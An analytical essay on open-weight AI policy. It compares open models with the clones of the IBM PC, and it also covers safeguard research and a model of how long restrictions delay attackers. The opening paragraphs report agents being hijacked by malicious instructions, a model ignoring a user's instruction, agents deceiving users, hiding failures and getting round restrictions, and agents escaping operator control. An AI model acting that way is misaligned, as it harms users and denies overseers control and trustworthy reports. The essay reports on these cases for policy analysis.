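In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with American ones on 19 benchmarks and found that the DeepSeek models had security weaknesses that put developers and users at risk, according to a summary by Longterm Wiki. Agents running on the most secure of the three were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents running on leading American models. But CAISI later tested GLM-5.2, which seemed harder to hijack than the other Chinese open models the agency had examined. A buyer therefore learns more about a model's security from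 tests of that model than from its country of origin.

Models can also disobey their own users. Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so to reach the right answer, Help Net Security reported. Reuters counted at least 20 studies in which agents running on Chinese models deceived users, hid failures or tried to get round restrictions, according to The Straits Times. Reuters found no evidence that any of these agents had escaped their operators' control, as agents from American laboratories did in 2026.

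A restriction on use can reduce this kind of danger, because the businesses that must obey it are the ones at risk. A government department would be sensible to avoid a model whose agents are easy to hijack, but that doesn't justify keeping the model from a company that uses it to summarise public documents and gives it no passwords. Most of these risks fall on the business that chose the model or on its customers, so liability for leaked data already gives the business a reason to be careful.

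### Safeguards meant to survive further training

A developer can estimate how dangerous attackers could make its model by first trying to make it dangerous. OpenAI did this before publishing gpt-oss, as Wallace, Watkins and colleagues describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They trained the model to be as capable as possible at hacking exercises and, with web search, at dangerous biology. The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of danger, and was only slightly better at biology than existing open models. Somebody else might find a better training method, though, and a comparison with the open models of 2025 is weak evidence about a model released now.

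The most promising protection so far is filtering the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing text about biological threats. The models resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could withstand. Filtering did not worsen their performance on unrelated tasks. But the models could still use the missing information if someone put it in a prompt or gave them a search tool that could find it. Filtering therefore protects best when the dangerous information is hard to find elsewhere.

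Moonshot tried something similar with hacking, removing cybersecurity data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it published in November. The released model solved 81% of problems on Moonshot's own hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a version without the restrictions, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The figures don't show how much of the lost ability an attacker could restore by training the model on hacking data.

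Even the weakened model beat GLM-5.3, which scored 57.1% on the same test. In results that IT之家 published, an October version of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%, higher than K3.1 Pro. If attackers can download that version, as they could earlier releases of V4.1-Flash, Moonshot's restraint makes little difference to them on tasks of this kind, because a safeguard on one open model prevents only the harm that attackers could not do with another.

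When developers filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data, they lose it too. Modular training aims to confine that knowledge to a part of the model that the developer can remove before publishing the rest. The developer could still offer the complete model to approved biologists or security teams. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues tested a related method on small models in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025). Restoring the removed knowledge took an attacker seven times as many steps of further training as it did with a common method that suppresses knowledge after training. Methods that work on small models may not work on one the size of Kimi K3, and in July Anthropic gave no results from its own research with AE Studio.

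### How long each restriction would delay an attacker

Attackers who rely on open weights get a dangerous ability when the first open model with that ability appears, whichever country it comes from. Suppose a closed model has the ability first, the best American open model gains it *a* months later, and the best foreign open model gains it *f* months after the closed model. Without any restriction, attackers get the ability after *a* or *f* months, whichever is smaller.

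If the United States bans its own developers from releasing weights, attackers have to wait for the foreign model. This delays them by *f* − *a* months if the American model would have come first, and otherwise not at all. A required American test has the same effect for any model that fails it, but doesn't affect a foreign model whose developer ignores it.

On recent evidence, the delay would be about zero. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, one of the leading American open models, scored 140.8 on Epoch AI's general index when it came out in August 2025. Ten weeks earlier, DeepSeek had released a model that scored 142.2, and in July Alibaba released one that scored 145.8. These scores have wide margins of error, but by April 2026 Kimi K2.6 was nearly 11 points ahead of gpt-oss-120b. A release ban might still cause some delay in a field where the American model was unusually good, as gpt-oss perhaps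 was in biology. The delay would also be longer if American developers caught up with Chinese ones.

Banning law-abiding businesses from using foreign models does not change *a* or *f*, so it does not delay attackers. At most, it inconveniences amateurs who rent a model from an American host, because they would have to find a host abroad.

Chip controls can increase *f* for future models. An international agreement could go further and directly set the earliest date for publishing weights. Suppose every country with capable developers agreed that nobody would publish the weights of a model with a certain dangerous ability until *h* months after the first closed model had it. If *h* is longer than the existing lag, the agreement would delay attackers by the difference.

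The table compares these restrictions using invented figures. In the first case, the Chinese open model appears after five months and the American one after twelve. In the second, the American model appears after three months and the Chinese one after five. The chip controls slow Chinese developers by three months, and the international agreement requires everyone to wait twelve months.

| Restriction | Added delay if the Chinese model comes first | Added delay if the American model comes first |
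|---|---|---|
| American ban on releasing weights | None | 2 months |
| American ban on using Chinese models | None | None |
| Chip controls on China | 3 months | None |
| Release ban and chip controls together | 3 months | 5 months |
| International agreement | 7 months | 9 months |

Only the agreement to wait would delay attackers much in both cases, because under every other policy they can use whichever model remains. Hacking abilities currently reach open models about four to seven months after closed ones, so an agreement to wait six months would add two months at most. If open models caught up with closed ones, it would add all six.

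The calculation for a release ban assumes that Chinese developers would progress just as fast without American open models to learn from. The figure for chip controls assumes that Chinese laboratories cannot make up for lost computing power with better methods. The agreement needs China's cooperation and tests that reliably detect the dangerous ability. If a single capable developer refused to comply, attackers could use its model, and the other developers' delay would achieve nothing. The calculation also leaves out attackers who steal a closed model or build their own.

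The same delay helps some defenders more than others. Browser makers send updates to users every week, so most could protect themselves within the current lag. Hospitals are slower. Henry Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI points out that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot (The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*). If hospitals need two years on average to improve their security, and the time varies as it does in Commey's model, about 19% will be ready after five months and 39% after twelve, so the extra seven months would protect about one hospital in five.

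Amodei expects defence in biology to take years. Seven months would be too short to prepare vaccines against an unknown virus, but it might be enough to introduce stricter screening of DNA orders if governments had already written the rules.

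## How the IBM PC was cloned, and how governments restricted trade in computers

Cheap imitations have challenged a dominant computer company before. In 1980 IBM had about 40% of the world computer market but sold nothing to compete with the small machines of Apple, Tandy and Commodore. Its Personal Computer, released in 1981, set the industry standard within a few years, but other companies later sold most of the machines that met that standard. Governments also restricted trade in computers during those years, but IBM asked for few of the restrictions and opposed at least one.

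### A computer made of other companies' parts

IBM normally built its own parts. According to *The IBM PC, Part 1* (2026), an internal study found that the company couldn't make a small computer this way, because parts obtained through its usual channels would cost more than the machine could sell for. Frank Cary, the chief executive, let a small group in Boca Raton, Florida, ignore the usual rules if it could have a computer on sale within a year. IBM projects typically took closer to five years, according to OS/2 Museum's *The IBM PC, 41 Years Ago*, so the deadline left no time for custom chips or major new software.

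The group bought disk drives from Tandon, power supplies from Zenith and the 8088 processor from Intel. IBM's own factories had to bid against outside suppliers. The group also published the machine's technical details so that other companies could make programs and expansion cards for it.

IBM wanted to use CP/M, an operating system that ran on many small business computers, but it could not agree terms with its maker, Digital Research. Microsoft, then a supplier of programming languages, offered a close imitation of CP/M written at a small Seattle firm, and in July 1981 bought all the rights to it for $50,000. IBM sold this program as PC-DOS. But IBM's licence was not exclusive, so Microsoft could sell the same program to other computer makers as MS-DOS. Within a year of the PC's launch, Microsoft had licensed it to more than 70 of them.

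The PC went on sale on 12 August 1981. The basic model cost $1,565 without a disk drive, and a version comparable to a $2,800 Apple II cost $2,630, according to Hackaday's *The IBM PC That Broke IBM* (2017). The group had expected to sell a million in three years, but IBM's planners thought this absurd and cut the forecast to 200,000, which limited supply. Sales did reach a million. In 1983 dealers were getting 60% or less of the PCs they wanted, and many customers who could not get one bought another company's machine.

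A competitor could buy the same processor from Intel and the same operating system from Microsoft. The main thing it could not buy was the BIOS (basic input/output system), a short program on a chip that starts the computer and links its software to its hardware. David Bradley, whom Thomsen interviewed in *IBM PC*, wrote the original code.

To compete with the IBM PC, a computer had to copy it closely. The best-selling spreadsheet, Lotus 1-2-3, sent its output straight to the PC's screen memory because going through the operating system was slow, so it failed on machines that ran MS-DOS but had different hardware. Texas Instruments, Tandy and others sold such machines, some of them faster than IBM's, but lost out to makers of exact copies, known as clones. More than 20 clones or near-clones were on the market by March 1983.

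### Apple v. Franklin

The law on copying a program like the BIOS was still unsettled when the first clones appeared. A lawsuit by Apple settled much of it. Franklin Computer, a company with about 75 employees, sold the ACE 100, which ran Apple II software. In May 1982 Apple sued Franklin for copying 14 programs, including Autostart ROM, which did some of the same work in an Apple II as the BIOS did in a PC.

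Franklin admitted copying Apple's programs. The copying would have been hard to deny because an Apple programmer, James Huston, had hidden his name in one of the programs and found it on Franklin's disk. Apple estimated that the programs had taken 46 months of one person's work and cost over $740,000.

Franklin's engineer testified that he had spent 30 to 40 hours considering whether to rewrite Autostart ROM. He decided against it because other companies' software jumped into the program at too many fixed points. Apple replied with evidence that Franklin could have rewritten it, and that others had already written compatible programs. Franklin's main defence was that copyright did not cover operating systems at all. A district judge had enough doubts about the law to refuse Apple an injunction in July 1982.

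The appeals court reversed that decision on 30 August 1983. In *Apple Computer, Inc. v. Franklin Computer Corporation*, Judge Sloviter (1983) wrote that copyright protects a program even in object code, the zeros and ones that a processor runs and hardly anybody can read. The court held that copyright also protects operating systems and programs stored on chips. Franklin wanted to run all Apple II software, but the court held that this was a commercial goal and didn't give the company a right to copy Apple's programs.

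The court left Franklin one possible defense. Copyright protects the way an author expresses an idea, not the idea itself. If there were only one or a few ways to write a program that did the same job, protecting the program would amount to protecting the idea, and Franklin could copy it. The companies settled before the lower court decided whether this was true.

Competitors could therefore make a program that did everything the original did, as long as they wrote the instructions themselves. Proving that they had was difficult, particularly for the BIOS, because IBM had printed the whole program in its technical manual, which any engineer who knew the PC well had probably read.

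### Clean-room design

Clean-room design was a way to produce that proof. History of Information's *Phoenix Technologies Produces the First Commercially Available IBM PC Compatible ROM Bios* describes the method's three steps.

1. Engineers who have read IBM's code write a specification of what each part of the BIOS does, without saying how.
2. They give the specification, and nothing else, to programmers who have never seen the code.
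3. Those programmers write a new BIOS that meets the specification.

One routine in the IBM BIOS, for example, shows a letter on the screen. A program puts the number 14 in one of the processor's storage slots and the letter's code in another, then triggers interrupt number 16, which hands control to the BIOS to display the letter and move the cursor along. A clone has to respond to the same numbers, or existing software will not work, so the specification lists them. But many different sequences of instructions can draw the letter, and the new programmers have to write their own.

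If the programmers' code happens to resemble IBM's in places, the company can show that they never had access to the original. Independent creation is a complete defence to a copyright claim, however similar the results. The law does not require a clean room. A programmer who had read the manual could still write original code, but would find it much harder to convince a judge that it was original.

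Columbia Data Products, which released the first close copy of the PC in June 1982, used this method. So did Compaq, which three managers from Texas Instruments had founded earlier that year. It announced its portable PC in November. Compaq's lawyers warned that anybody who had even glanced at IBM's code could taint the project. One of its programmers read the code and wrote the specification, and another, who had not seen the code, wrote Compaq's version from scratch. The work reportedly cost about $1 million. Compaq sold $111 million worth of computers in 1983, its first full year.

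Both companies used the clean-room method before the appeals court ruled in Apple's favour. Columbia's machine came out before any decision in the case, and Compaq announced its own while the district judge's decision for Franklin still stood. The ruling therefore came too late to prompt the first clean-room clones, but it made the method necessary for everyone else by removing the main legal argument of makers that had simply copied.

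Compaq did not share its BIOS, so each new competitor would have had to repeat the work. But in May 1984, Phoenix Technologies began selling a clean-room BIOS to any company that wanted one. Phoenix reportedly looked for programmers who had never written software for Intel's processors, and found some who had worked with a Texas Instruments chip. A small firm could now buy every important part of a PC, including the BIOS, which IBM had kept for itself.

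The labour needed to write a BIOS was never much of a barrier. IBM later said that the version for its 1984 model, the PC AT, took at least two and a half person-years to write and two to test. A competitor with a few good programmers could do that much work, and Phoenix could spread the expense over many customers.

### IBM's responses

IBM first threatened legal action against Eagle Computer, Corona Data Systems and a smaller firm, Handwell, all of which had copied its code. All three settled, and by early 1984 Eagle and Corona had agreed to stop using the disputed BIOS. IBM did not threaten Columbia or Compaq in this way.

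IBM had more success with patents. A patent covers an invention even if someone else arrives at it independently, so clean-room design is no defence. IBM had few if any patents on the PC as a whole, but it had thousands on computing in general, and a clone was likely to use some of them. In 1988 IBM raised its maximum patent royalty from 1% of a product's sales to 5%, or from $20 to $100 on a $2,000 computer. IBM made money from the clones and raised its competitors' costs, but it could not stop them. Large companies with patents of their own could bargain for better terms.

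IBM's boldest response was the PS/2 family, introduced in April 1987. Most of the new machines used a new bus, the set of connections between a computer's processor and its expansion cards, called Micro Channel. It was faster and easier to set up than the old bus. IBM owned Micro Channel, so other companies needed a licence to use it, and IBM reportedly also asked them to pay royalties on the compatible machines they had already sold.

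The PS/2 ran existing programs, but its Micro Channel slots did not accept existing expansion cards. A business that owned many of these cards had good reason to buy its next computer from a clone maker. In September 1988 Compaq and eight other companies announced a faster version of the old bus that still accepted old cards. Micro Channel never became the standard, and IBM itself kept selling some computers with the old bus.

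By then IBM had also lost its technical lead. Compaq brought out a PC with Intel's new 386 processor in September 1986, months before IBM did. Buyers accepted it as a proper PC because it ran the software they owned, and they no longer waited to see what IBM would do.

### Cheaper computers, and who kept the money

The first successful clones were not especially cheap. Compaq's portable cost about $3,000, and it appealed to buyers because they could carry it and shops had it in stock. Prices fell faster once anyone could buy a BIOS. In 1985 the American company Leading Edge sold a PC made in South Korea by Daewoo for $1,495, including a screen and two disk drives. IBM had charged more than that in 1981 for a PC without a screen or disk drives.

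The economists Ernst Berndt and Zvi Griliches estimated that, after inflation, the price of a personal computer of a given quality fell by about 28% a year between 1982 and 1988. At that rate, the equivalent of a $3,000 computer would have cost about $420 six years later. Most of the fall probably came from cheaper chips, which would have made computers cheaper even without clones, but competition meant that buyers got the benefit.

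IBM's market share is hard to trace from year to year because some counts include home computers such as the Commodore 64 and others cover only business machines. In the spring of 1983 IBM was selling about as many personal computers as Apple or Tandy. By the early 1990s about 85% of the machines sold were IBM-compatible, according to *Chapter Nine* of Robert X. Cringely's history of the industry. Most estimates gave IBM itself less than a fifth of the market. Compaq overtook IBM as the largest maker in 1994, and in 2005 IBM sold its PC business to the Chinese company Lenovo.

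The clone makers kept little of what IBM lost. The table shows four companies' reported results for financial years ending between June 1992 and January 1993.

| Company | What it sold | Sales | Profit | Profit as a share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Operating systems and other software | $2.8 billion | $708 million | 26% |
| Intel | Processors and other chips | $5.8 billion | $1,067 million | 18% |
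| Compaq | Complete computers | $4.1 billion | $213 million | 5% |
| Dell | Complete computers | $2.0 billion | $102 million | 5% |

A customer who disliked Dell's price could buy a nearly identical machine from Compaq or a hundred smaller companies. But those companies had little choice of operating system or processor. Microsoft had no serious competitor for most of the decade. Digital Research's rival system for the PC arrived months late and cost $240, six times as much as PC-DOS. Microsoft later strengthened its position by giving discounts to manufacturers that paid it for every computer they shipped, even those without MS-DOS. The American government made it agree to stop in 1994.

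At first, other companies, including AMD, had licences to make Intel's 8088, because IBM wanted more than one supplier. But Intel refused to license AMD to make the 386, and AMD did not sell its own version until 1991. For several years, anyone who wanted the latest kind of PC had to pay whatever Intel charged for the processor.

The clones were only part of the reason IBM lost about $5 billion in 1992. Most of its profit had come from large mainframe computers, and demand for those was falling as customers moved more of their work to networks of small machines, whether IBM or another company made them.

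### Who asked for protection

IBM's lawsuits, royalties and new designs were private measures, but governments also restricted the trade in computers. The companies that benefited from these restrictions were often small or made parts.

| Measure | Who asked for it | Who gained | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order against Apple II copies, 1984 | Apple | Apple | Importers, and buyers who wanted a cheaper Apple II |
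| US seizures of machines with copied BIOS chips | IBM | IBM, and clone makers that had written their own BIOS | Importers and their suppliers in Asia |
| US–Japan semiconductor agreement, 1986 | American chipmakers | The remaining American memory makers, and Japanese ones | Computer makers and their customers |
| US tariffs on some Japanese computers, 1987 | American chipmakers | Other companies that sold similar computers | Japanese manufacturers and American buyers |
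| US duties on flat-panel screens, 1991 | Small American screen makers | Hardly anyone in the United States | American laptop makers and their workers |
| Brazil's reserved market, 1977–1992 | Nationalist officials | Brazilian makers of computers and parts | Brazilian businesses, public bodies and consumers |

### Copied chips at the border

The broadest American order against clones protected Apple. The U.S. International Trade Commission's *Certain Personal Computers and Components Thereof* records that Apple complained in January 1983 about imported copies of the Apple II. The case eventually named 21 companies, 14 of them in Taiwan or Hong Kong, but only two took part in the main hearing. On 9 March 1984 the commission issued a general exclusion order, which applies to every importer, not just the companies named.

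The order kept out computers that used two of Apple's patented methods for displaying colour or contained programs substantially similar to Apple's. It also covered some unfinished machines, because an importer could otherwise have brought in a board with no programs on it and added chips containing the copied programs in California. A machine with entirely original programs could still be barred if it infringed the patents.

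The copies were often blatant. Boing Boing's *Taiwan used to make unlicensed Apple II clones* (2023) describes a 1985 television report that showed machines called Banana, Orange and Pineapple. Some came with a photocopy of Apple's manual in which the maker had replaced the word "Apple".

IBM used a similar but narrower procedure. It registered its BIOS copyrights with the customs service, which could then detain suspicious shipments. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Copyright Infringement* (1989) concerns 50 Taiwanese circuit boards with a BIOS from Award Software. A government laboratory found about a third of IBM's code in that BIOS. IBM's lawyer counted at least 640 copied instructions out of about 1,386, some of them rearranged where the order made no difference. The importer showed a contract under which the manufacturer had bought the BIOS from Award, but officials ruled that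 only IBM could license IBM's code and that the boards could be seized.

A second ruling, U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Copyright Infringement* (1990), dealt with six computers from South Korea. The importer relied on a licence that Phoenix had given Samsung, but the chip that IBM examined contained a BIOS by another company, NCR, so the ruling was not a rejection of Phoenix's clean-room BIOS. According to IBM's analysis, at least 456 of the 760 instructions in the largest section of NCR's code were identical to IBM's. NCR's code also contained a mistake that IBM had since corrected in its own.

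In both rulings, Customs relied heavily on IBM's analysis and inferred from the similarity of the programs that the makers must have copied. Good clean-room records might have overcome that inference, but neither importer offered any. Delay could also hurt an importer badly, even if the complaint turned out to be wrong. Officials in Los Angeles asked for the first ruling in September 1988 and got it 14 months later, by which time the boards had lost much of their value.

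The United States seems never to have banned IBM-compatible PCs as a class. Customs officers counted copied instructions, which would have been pointless if every clone had been illegal, and the trade commission wrote that it meant to act "without disrupting lawful trade in personal computers". American shops openly sold compatible machines from Daewoo, Epson and many others.

### Memory chips, laptops and screens

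In the early 1980s Japanese companies took over most of the market for memory chips. Intel stopped making the main type of memory in 1985. That year the Semiconductor Industry Association asked the American government to act against Japan's trade practices, and individual American chipmakers filed complaints accusing Japanese companies of dumping. Under an agreement signed in September 1986, Japanese companies promised not to sell chips below minimum prices that the Commerce Department calculated from each company's costs. The American side also expected foreign chips to reach a fifth of the Japanese market within five years.

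Memory prices rose sharply in 1987 and 1988, because of a boom in computer sales as well as the agreement. This raised costs for American computer makers. A PC with one megabyte of memory typically needed 36 of the common 256-kilobit chips, so every extra dollar per chip added $36 to its cost. Texas Instruments and Micron, two American companies that still made memory, benefited, but Japanese companies collected most of the extra money because they made most of the chips. When the two governments renewed the agreement in 1991, they dropped the minimum prices, as American computer makers had wanted.

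The Reagan administration imposed the 1987 tariffs to punish Japan for breaking this agreement. It said that Japan was still dumping chips in other countries and had not opened its own market. In April it put a 100% tariff on $300 million worth of Japanese goods, including some desktop and laptop computers, television sets and power tools. Officials chose products that Americans could also buy from other sources. The tariffs were meant to pressure Japan over chips, not to protect American PC makers. The administration lifted some of them later that year, and the rest ended in 1991.

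American duties on flat-panel screens hurt the computer makers that used them. A group of small American manufacturers complained in 1990 that Japanese companies were dumping screens, and in 1991 the government imposed a duty of about 63% on active-matrix displays, the kind in the best laptops. Apple, Compaq and IBM objected. The American screen manufacturers could not supply them with enough screens, and the duty did not apply to screens imported inside finished computers, so companies could avoid it by building laptops abroad. Several moved production or planned to. The government revoked the duty on active-matrix screens in 1993, after the main American maker withdrew its support.

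### Brazil's reserved market

Brazil went much further than the United States. From 1977, its military government reserved the small-computer market for Brazilian companies. IBM could make mainframes there, but not PCs. According to Langer's *Generations of Scientists and Engineers*, most scholars attribute the policy to nationalist officials who wanted the country to have its own technology. The PC companies it protected took apart American computers and built clones for the local market, at first mostly of Apple's and similar machines, and later of IBM's.

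The policy did create an industry. Langer called Brazil one of the world's major microcomputer manufacturers, and Beck's *Computer bargaining in Mexico and Brazil 1970-1990* credits the government with drawing local banks and industrial groups into the business and building local technical ability. Luzio and Greenstein's *Measuring the Performance of a Protected Infant Industry* (1993) provides the best evidence on what Brazilians paid for this.

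They collected the prices of 513 models from lists that the newspaper *Folha de São Paulo* published between October 1984 and July 1992. Computers changed so much in those years that comparing average prices would have meant little. They therefore used the hedonic method, which treats a computer's price as the sum of what buyers pay for its features. In simplified form, their equation was

ln *P* = *a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *g*<sub>t</sub>,

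where *P* is the price, each *x* is a feature such as memory or disk capacity, each *b* shows how much that feature adds, and *g*<sub>t</sub> is the effect of the quarter in which the price appeared. A computer with twice as much memory, for example, cost about 28% more, all else being equal. Changes in *g*<sub>t</sub> show how the price of an unchanged computer moved over time. They then compared the results with Berndt and Griliches' estimates for the United States.

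Brazilian computers improved quickly but stayed behind American ones. In 1985, a buyer in Brazil got as much computer for the money as an American buyer had in mid-1981. The lag was typically three to five years, but by 1990 it was more than five.

To estimate what this cost buyers, Luzio and Greenstein asked how much better off they would have been at American prices. Their figures follow the formula

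loss = *k* × *S* × (1 + *e* × *k* / 2).

*S* is what Brazilians spent on legal local computers, *k* is the share by which the American price was lower, and *e*, set at 1.5, measures how much purchases rise when prices fall. In 1984, Brazilians spent $126.5 million on machines that would have cost 46.6% less in the United States, a saving of $59 million. The last part of the formula adds about $21 million for the benefit of the extra computers they would have bought at the lower price.

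| Year | Spending on legal local computers | American price as a share of Brazilian price | Estimated loss to buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | $127 million | 53% | $80 million |
| 1985 | $384 million | 63% | $179 million |
| 1986 | $746 million | 70% | $277 million |
| 1987 | $644 million | 84% | $112 million |
| 1988 | $279 million | 79% | $68 million |

The total is $716 million, or 33% of what buyers spent. Luzio and Greenstein called this a minimum in their working paper, but in the version published two years later (Luzio and Greenstein 1995) they lowered the loss to nearly 20% of spending. They also wrote in the working paper that similar computers cost 70 to 100% more in Brazil, but in the table the difference falls in that range only in 1984, when it was 87%. By 1988 it was 27%. Comparisons in dollars are unreliable for some of these years because the Brazilian government froze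 the official exchange rate. These problems make the exact amount uncertain, but they don't overturn the conclusion that buyers paid substantially more.

Protection cost individuals less than it cost large companies and public bodies, which were easy for inspectors to raid and so had to buy Brazilian machines. Individuals bought smuggled computers, which by one estimate made up 65% of the market by 1991. Ten local companies made about 80% of the legal sales. They had to buy many parts from Brazilian suppliers, who charged two to five times the international price for basic components, so some of the benefit of protection went to the parts makers.

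Fernando Collor, who became president in 1990, had promised to end the policy. The price of a given computer had been falling by about 5% a quarter before he took office, and fell by about 15% a quarter afterwards, as local companies cut prices and dropped their least efficient products. Many Brazilian engineers lost their jobs, and those who stayed eventually became sales representatives for joint ventures with foreign companies.

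## How well the PC clone comparison fits AI models

Someone who opposes restrictions on open-weight models could use the history of PC clones to argue as follows.

1. Clones made PCs cheaper and put them in many more hands.
2. If the American government had shielded IBM from clones, IBM would have gained at buyers' expense.
3. Open-weight models stand to the closed laboratories as clones stood to IBM.
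4. So restricting open-weight models would protect the closed laboratories at buyers' expense.

Steven Sinofsky, who once led the Office and Windows divisions at Microsoft, made a similar argument in early 2025. He wrote in *DeepSeek Has Been Inevitable and Here's Why (History Tells Us)* that history shows "core technologies become free / commodities". But his example from IBM is the mainframe, and he doesn't mention clones. IBM supplied over 90% of the computing power in the mainframe market, at ever lower prices, until Intel's chips provided computing power for even less. Pat Gelsinger, a former head of Intel, also saw DeepSeek as part of the industry's long history, according to Fortune (2025), but he did not predict who would win.

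If cheap AI was inevitable, as Sinofsky claims, a ban also looks less harmful, because it would protect incumbents only until somebody found a cheaper way. The clone argument holds only if that protection lasts long enough for buyers to notice.

### What a ban on clones would have done

Clones caused only part of the fall in PC prices, because chips were also getting cheaper. Berndt and Griliches estimated that prices fell by 28% a year, which would cut the price of a $3,000 computer by $2,580 over six years, to about $420. If cheaper chips alone would have cut prices by 20% a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, the computer would still have cost about $790, and clones would account for only $370 of the saving.

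The United States never banned clones as a class, so nobody can observe what a ban would have done for IBM. Brazil's reserved market shows that buyers pay more when a government keeps out cheaper computers. But Brazil kept out IBM's PCs too, and its policy protected local clone makers.

Still, IBM would probably have gained. Apple and Commodore would have kept competing for new customers, but a business that already owned PC software would have had to go to IBM for a new machine that could run it. The gain might have been smaller than IBM hoped. Programmers wrote for the PC partly because so many people had one, and if PCs had been more expensive and fewer people had owned them, some programmers might have written for Apple instead.

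### Who plays which part

The companies that host open models are closer to PC clone makers such as Compaq than Moonshot is. Compaq bought most of its parts and had to write only a short program, while Moonshot had to train a very large model.

| In the PC market | In the AI market | How close the match is |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | Closed laboratories | Both lead and have a reason to object, but several laboratories compete with each other |
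| Compaq and other clone makers | Companies that host open models | Both combine other companies' products and compete on price |
| Phoenix, which sold a BIOS to anyone | Moonshot, Z.ai and other open-weight developers | Both supply what a small firm could not easily make, but a model costs far more to produce |
| Intel | Nvidia | Both sell chips to nearly everyone in the market |
| Microsoft | Nobody yet | No company owns a system that every AI application has to run on |

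This arrangement also explains why a company short of chips might publish its model. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, points out that Kimi K3 can reach far more users through other companies' computers than through Moonshot's own. Phoenix similarly reached far more buyers through its customers than it could have by building computers itself.

Moonshot's licence makes the likeness to Phoenix even closer. Companies can use Kimi K3 internally for free. But Xu and Graham write in *Kimi's Tightrope* that a company with revenue above $20 million a year must make a separate agreement with Moonshot before selling access to the model. They think nearly every cloud platform that resells models is above that limit, and they expect Moonshot to take a share of the income.

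Such a fee limits how far competition between hosts can lower the price. If a host spends $8 on computing for every million tokens and owes Moonshot a fifth of its revenue, it must charge at least $10 to break even. A clone maker that disliked Phoenix's terms could buy a BIOS from Award, whereas only Moonshot can license Kimi K3. The host could switch to GLM-5.2, whose licence has no such condition, but it would then be offering a different model.

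The cost of training creates a larger problem for the comparison. Clones cut IBM's profits, but PCs kept improving because Intel and Microsoft kept investing in the most important parts. In AI, the closed laboratories themselves pay to train the most capable models. If cheap substitutes appear within months, those laboratories may invest less. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* raises this worry about models trained on a competitor's answers, and it would apply to some degree to any close substitute. The PC history is therefore a better guide to next year's prices than to how good models will be in five years.

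### Nvidia in Intel's place

The clone makers kept little of the money that IBM lost, and most of the profit went to Intel and Microsoft. In *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI*, Thorbecke similarly expects open AI models to redistribute revenue to chipmakers, cloud companies and application developers, and she calls Nvidia an "obvious winner".

Nvidia may be in an even stronger position than Intel was, because it makes chips and also owns CUDA, the software developers use to program them. Siegler, in *Thoughts on "Open" Models*, notes that Nvidia campaigns for open models but keeps CUDA closed, while Alibaba is opening its competing software. Siegler thinks Nvidia fears that one or two model makers could gain the kind of hold over the industry that Nvidia has now.

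But Nvidia profits from closed models too. According to Stratechery, chips are so scarce that Nvidia's customer SpaceXAI can resell computing power to Anthropic at a high margin, and Anthropic can still charge its own customers more than it pays. While the shortage lasts, switching to an open model may save less than the history of PC clones suggests, because the company hosting the model has to pay for the same scarce chips.

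This similarity also weakens the claim that restrictions would protect incumbents in general. A restriction would help the leading closed laboratories but could hurt Nvidia, which is an incumbent in its own market. IBM has changed sides since the 1980s and signed July's letter against restrictions.

### Substitutes that are only partly compatible

PC clones sold because they ran the same software as an IBM PC, and near-copies failed. Two AI models, by contrast, can give different answers to the same request, and the customer doesn't care which one wrote them if both are right. Thompson argues in Stratechery that the answers are interchangeable even though the tokens are not. He thinks several companies' models would work for a simple database application.

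A model can therefore win customers without matching the leader. Curt Meinhold, a technology executive quoted in The Week's *China’s ‘open-weight’ models might be the future*, said, "We need something good enough." For harder work, open models may be no substitute. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi estimated that Kimi K3 was at least four months behind the best closed models, and probably six, and expected it to lose to them in most direct comparisons.

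The cost of a ban depends partly on how fully open models can replace closed ones. Suppose a company spends $100,000 a year on closed models, and open models could do $40,000 worth of that work equally well. If a ban let the laboratories charge 25% more wherever open models now compete, the company would pay an extra $10,000. If open models could replace closed ones as completely as a clone replaced an IBM PC, it would pay an extra $25,000.

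The closed laboratories also have advantages that IBM lacked. By 1986 Compaq was ahead of IBM in using the newest processor, whereas open models still trail closed ones. Thompson expects the leading laboratories to be good at supplying older levels of ability cheaply, because they have had extra months to reduce running costs. They also learn from their customers' requests how to improve the next model, while IBM learned much less from a computer after selling it.

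Common standards could make models more like clones. Anthropic created the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets an application reach any tool or data source without a separate connection for each pairing. It works a little like the PC's expansion slots, whose details IBM also published. IBM later tried to replace those slots with a design it owned. Anthropic would find that harder because an independent foundation now hosts the protocol. The technology publisher O'Reilly calls this arrangement at least a partial guarantee. O'Reilly also expects companies to compete more over access to customers' information as models become alike. A laboratory might then keep its customers by holding their data, even if its model were no better than a free one.

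### Clean rooms and distillation

Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, call distillation reverse engineering, the term engineers also use for what Compaq did to the BIOS. In both cases somebody studies what a product does and builds another that does much the same. Lee (2026), in *The Law of Knowledge Distillation*, observes that a small student model often performs nearly as well as a teacher model that needs far more computing resources.

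For copyright purposes, distillation looks more like Compaq's method than Franklin's. Franklin copied Apple's programs, whereas a laboratory that distils a competitor's model asks it questions and probably never sees the code used to train it. The law firm Fenwick concludes in *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection* that copyright is "unlikely to offer meaningful protection" to the owner of the teacher model. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* stresses that the companies Anthropic accused had not hacked its systems or stolen code.

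Distillation differs from clean-room cloning because it needs continual access to the original model, often against its owner's terms. The programmers who wrote clean-room versions of IBM's BIOS never saw its code, and anyone could buy an IBM PC and its manual and study them. Claude's users agree not to train competing models on its answers, and Anthropic says Moonshot did so through false accounts.

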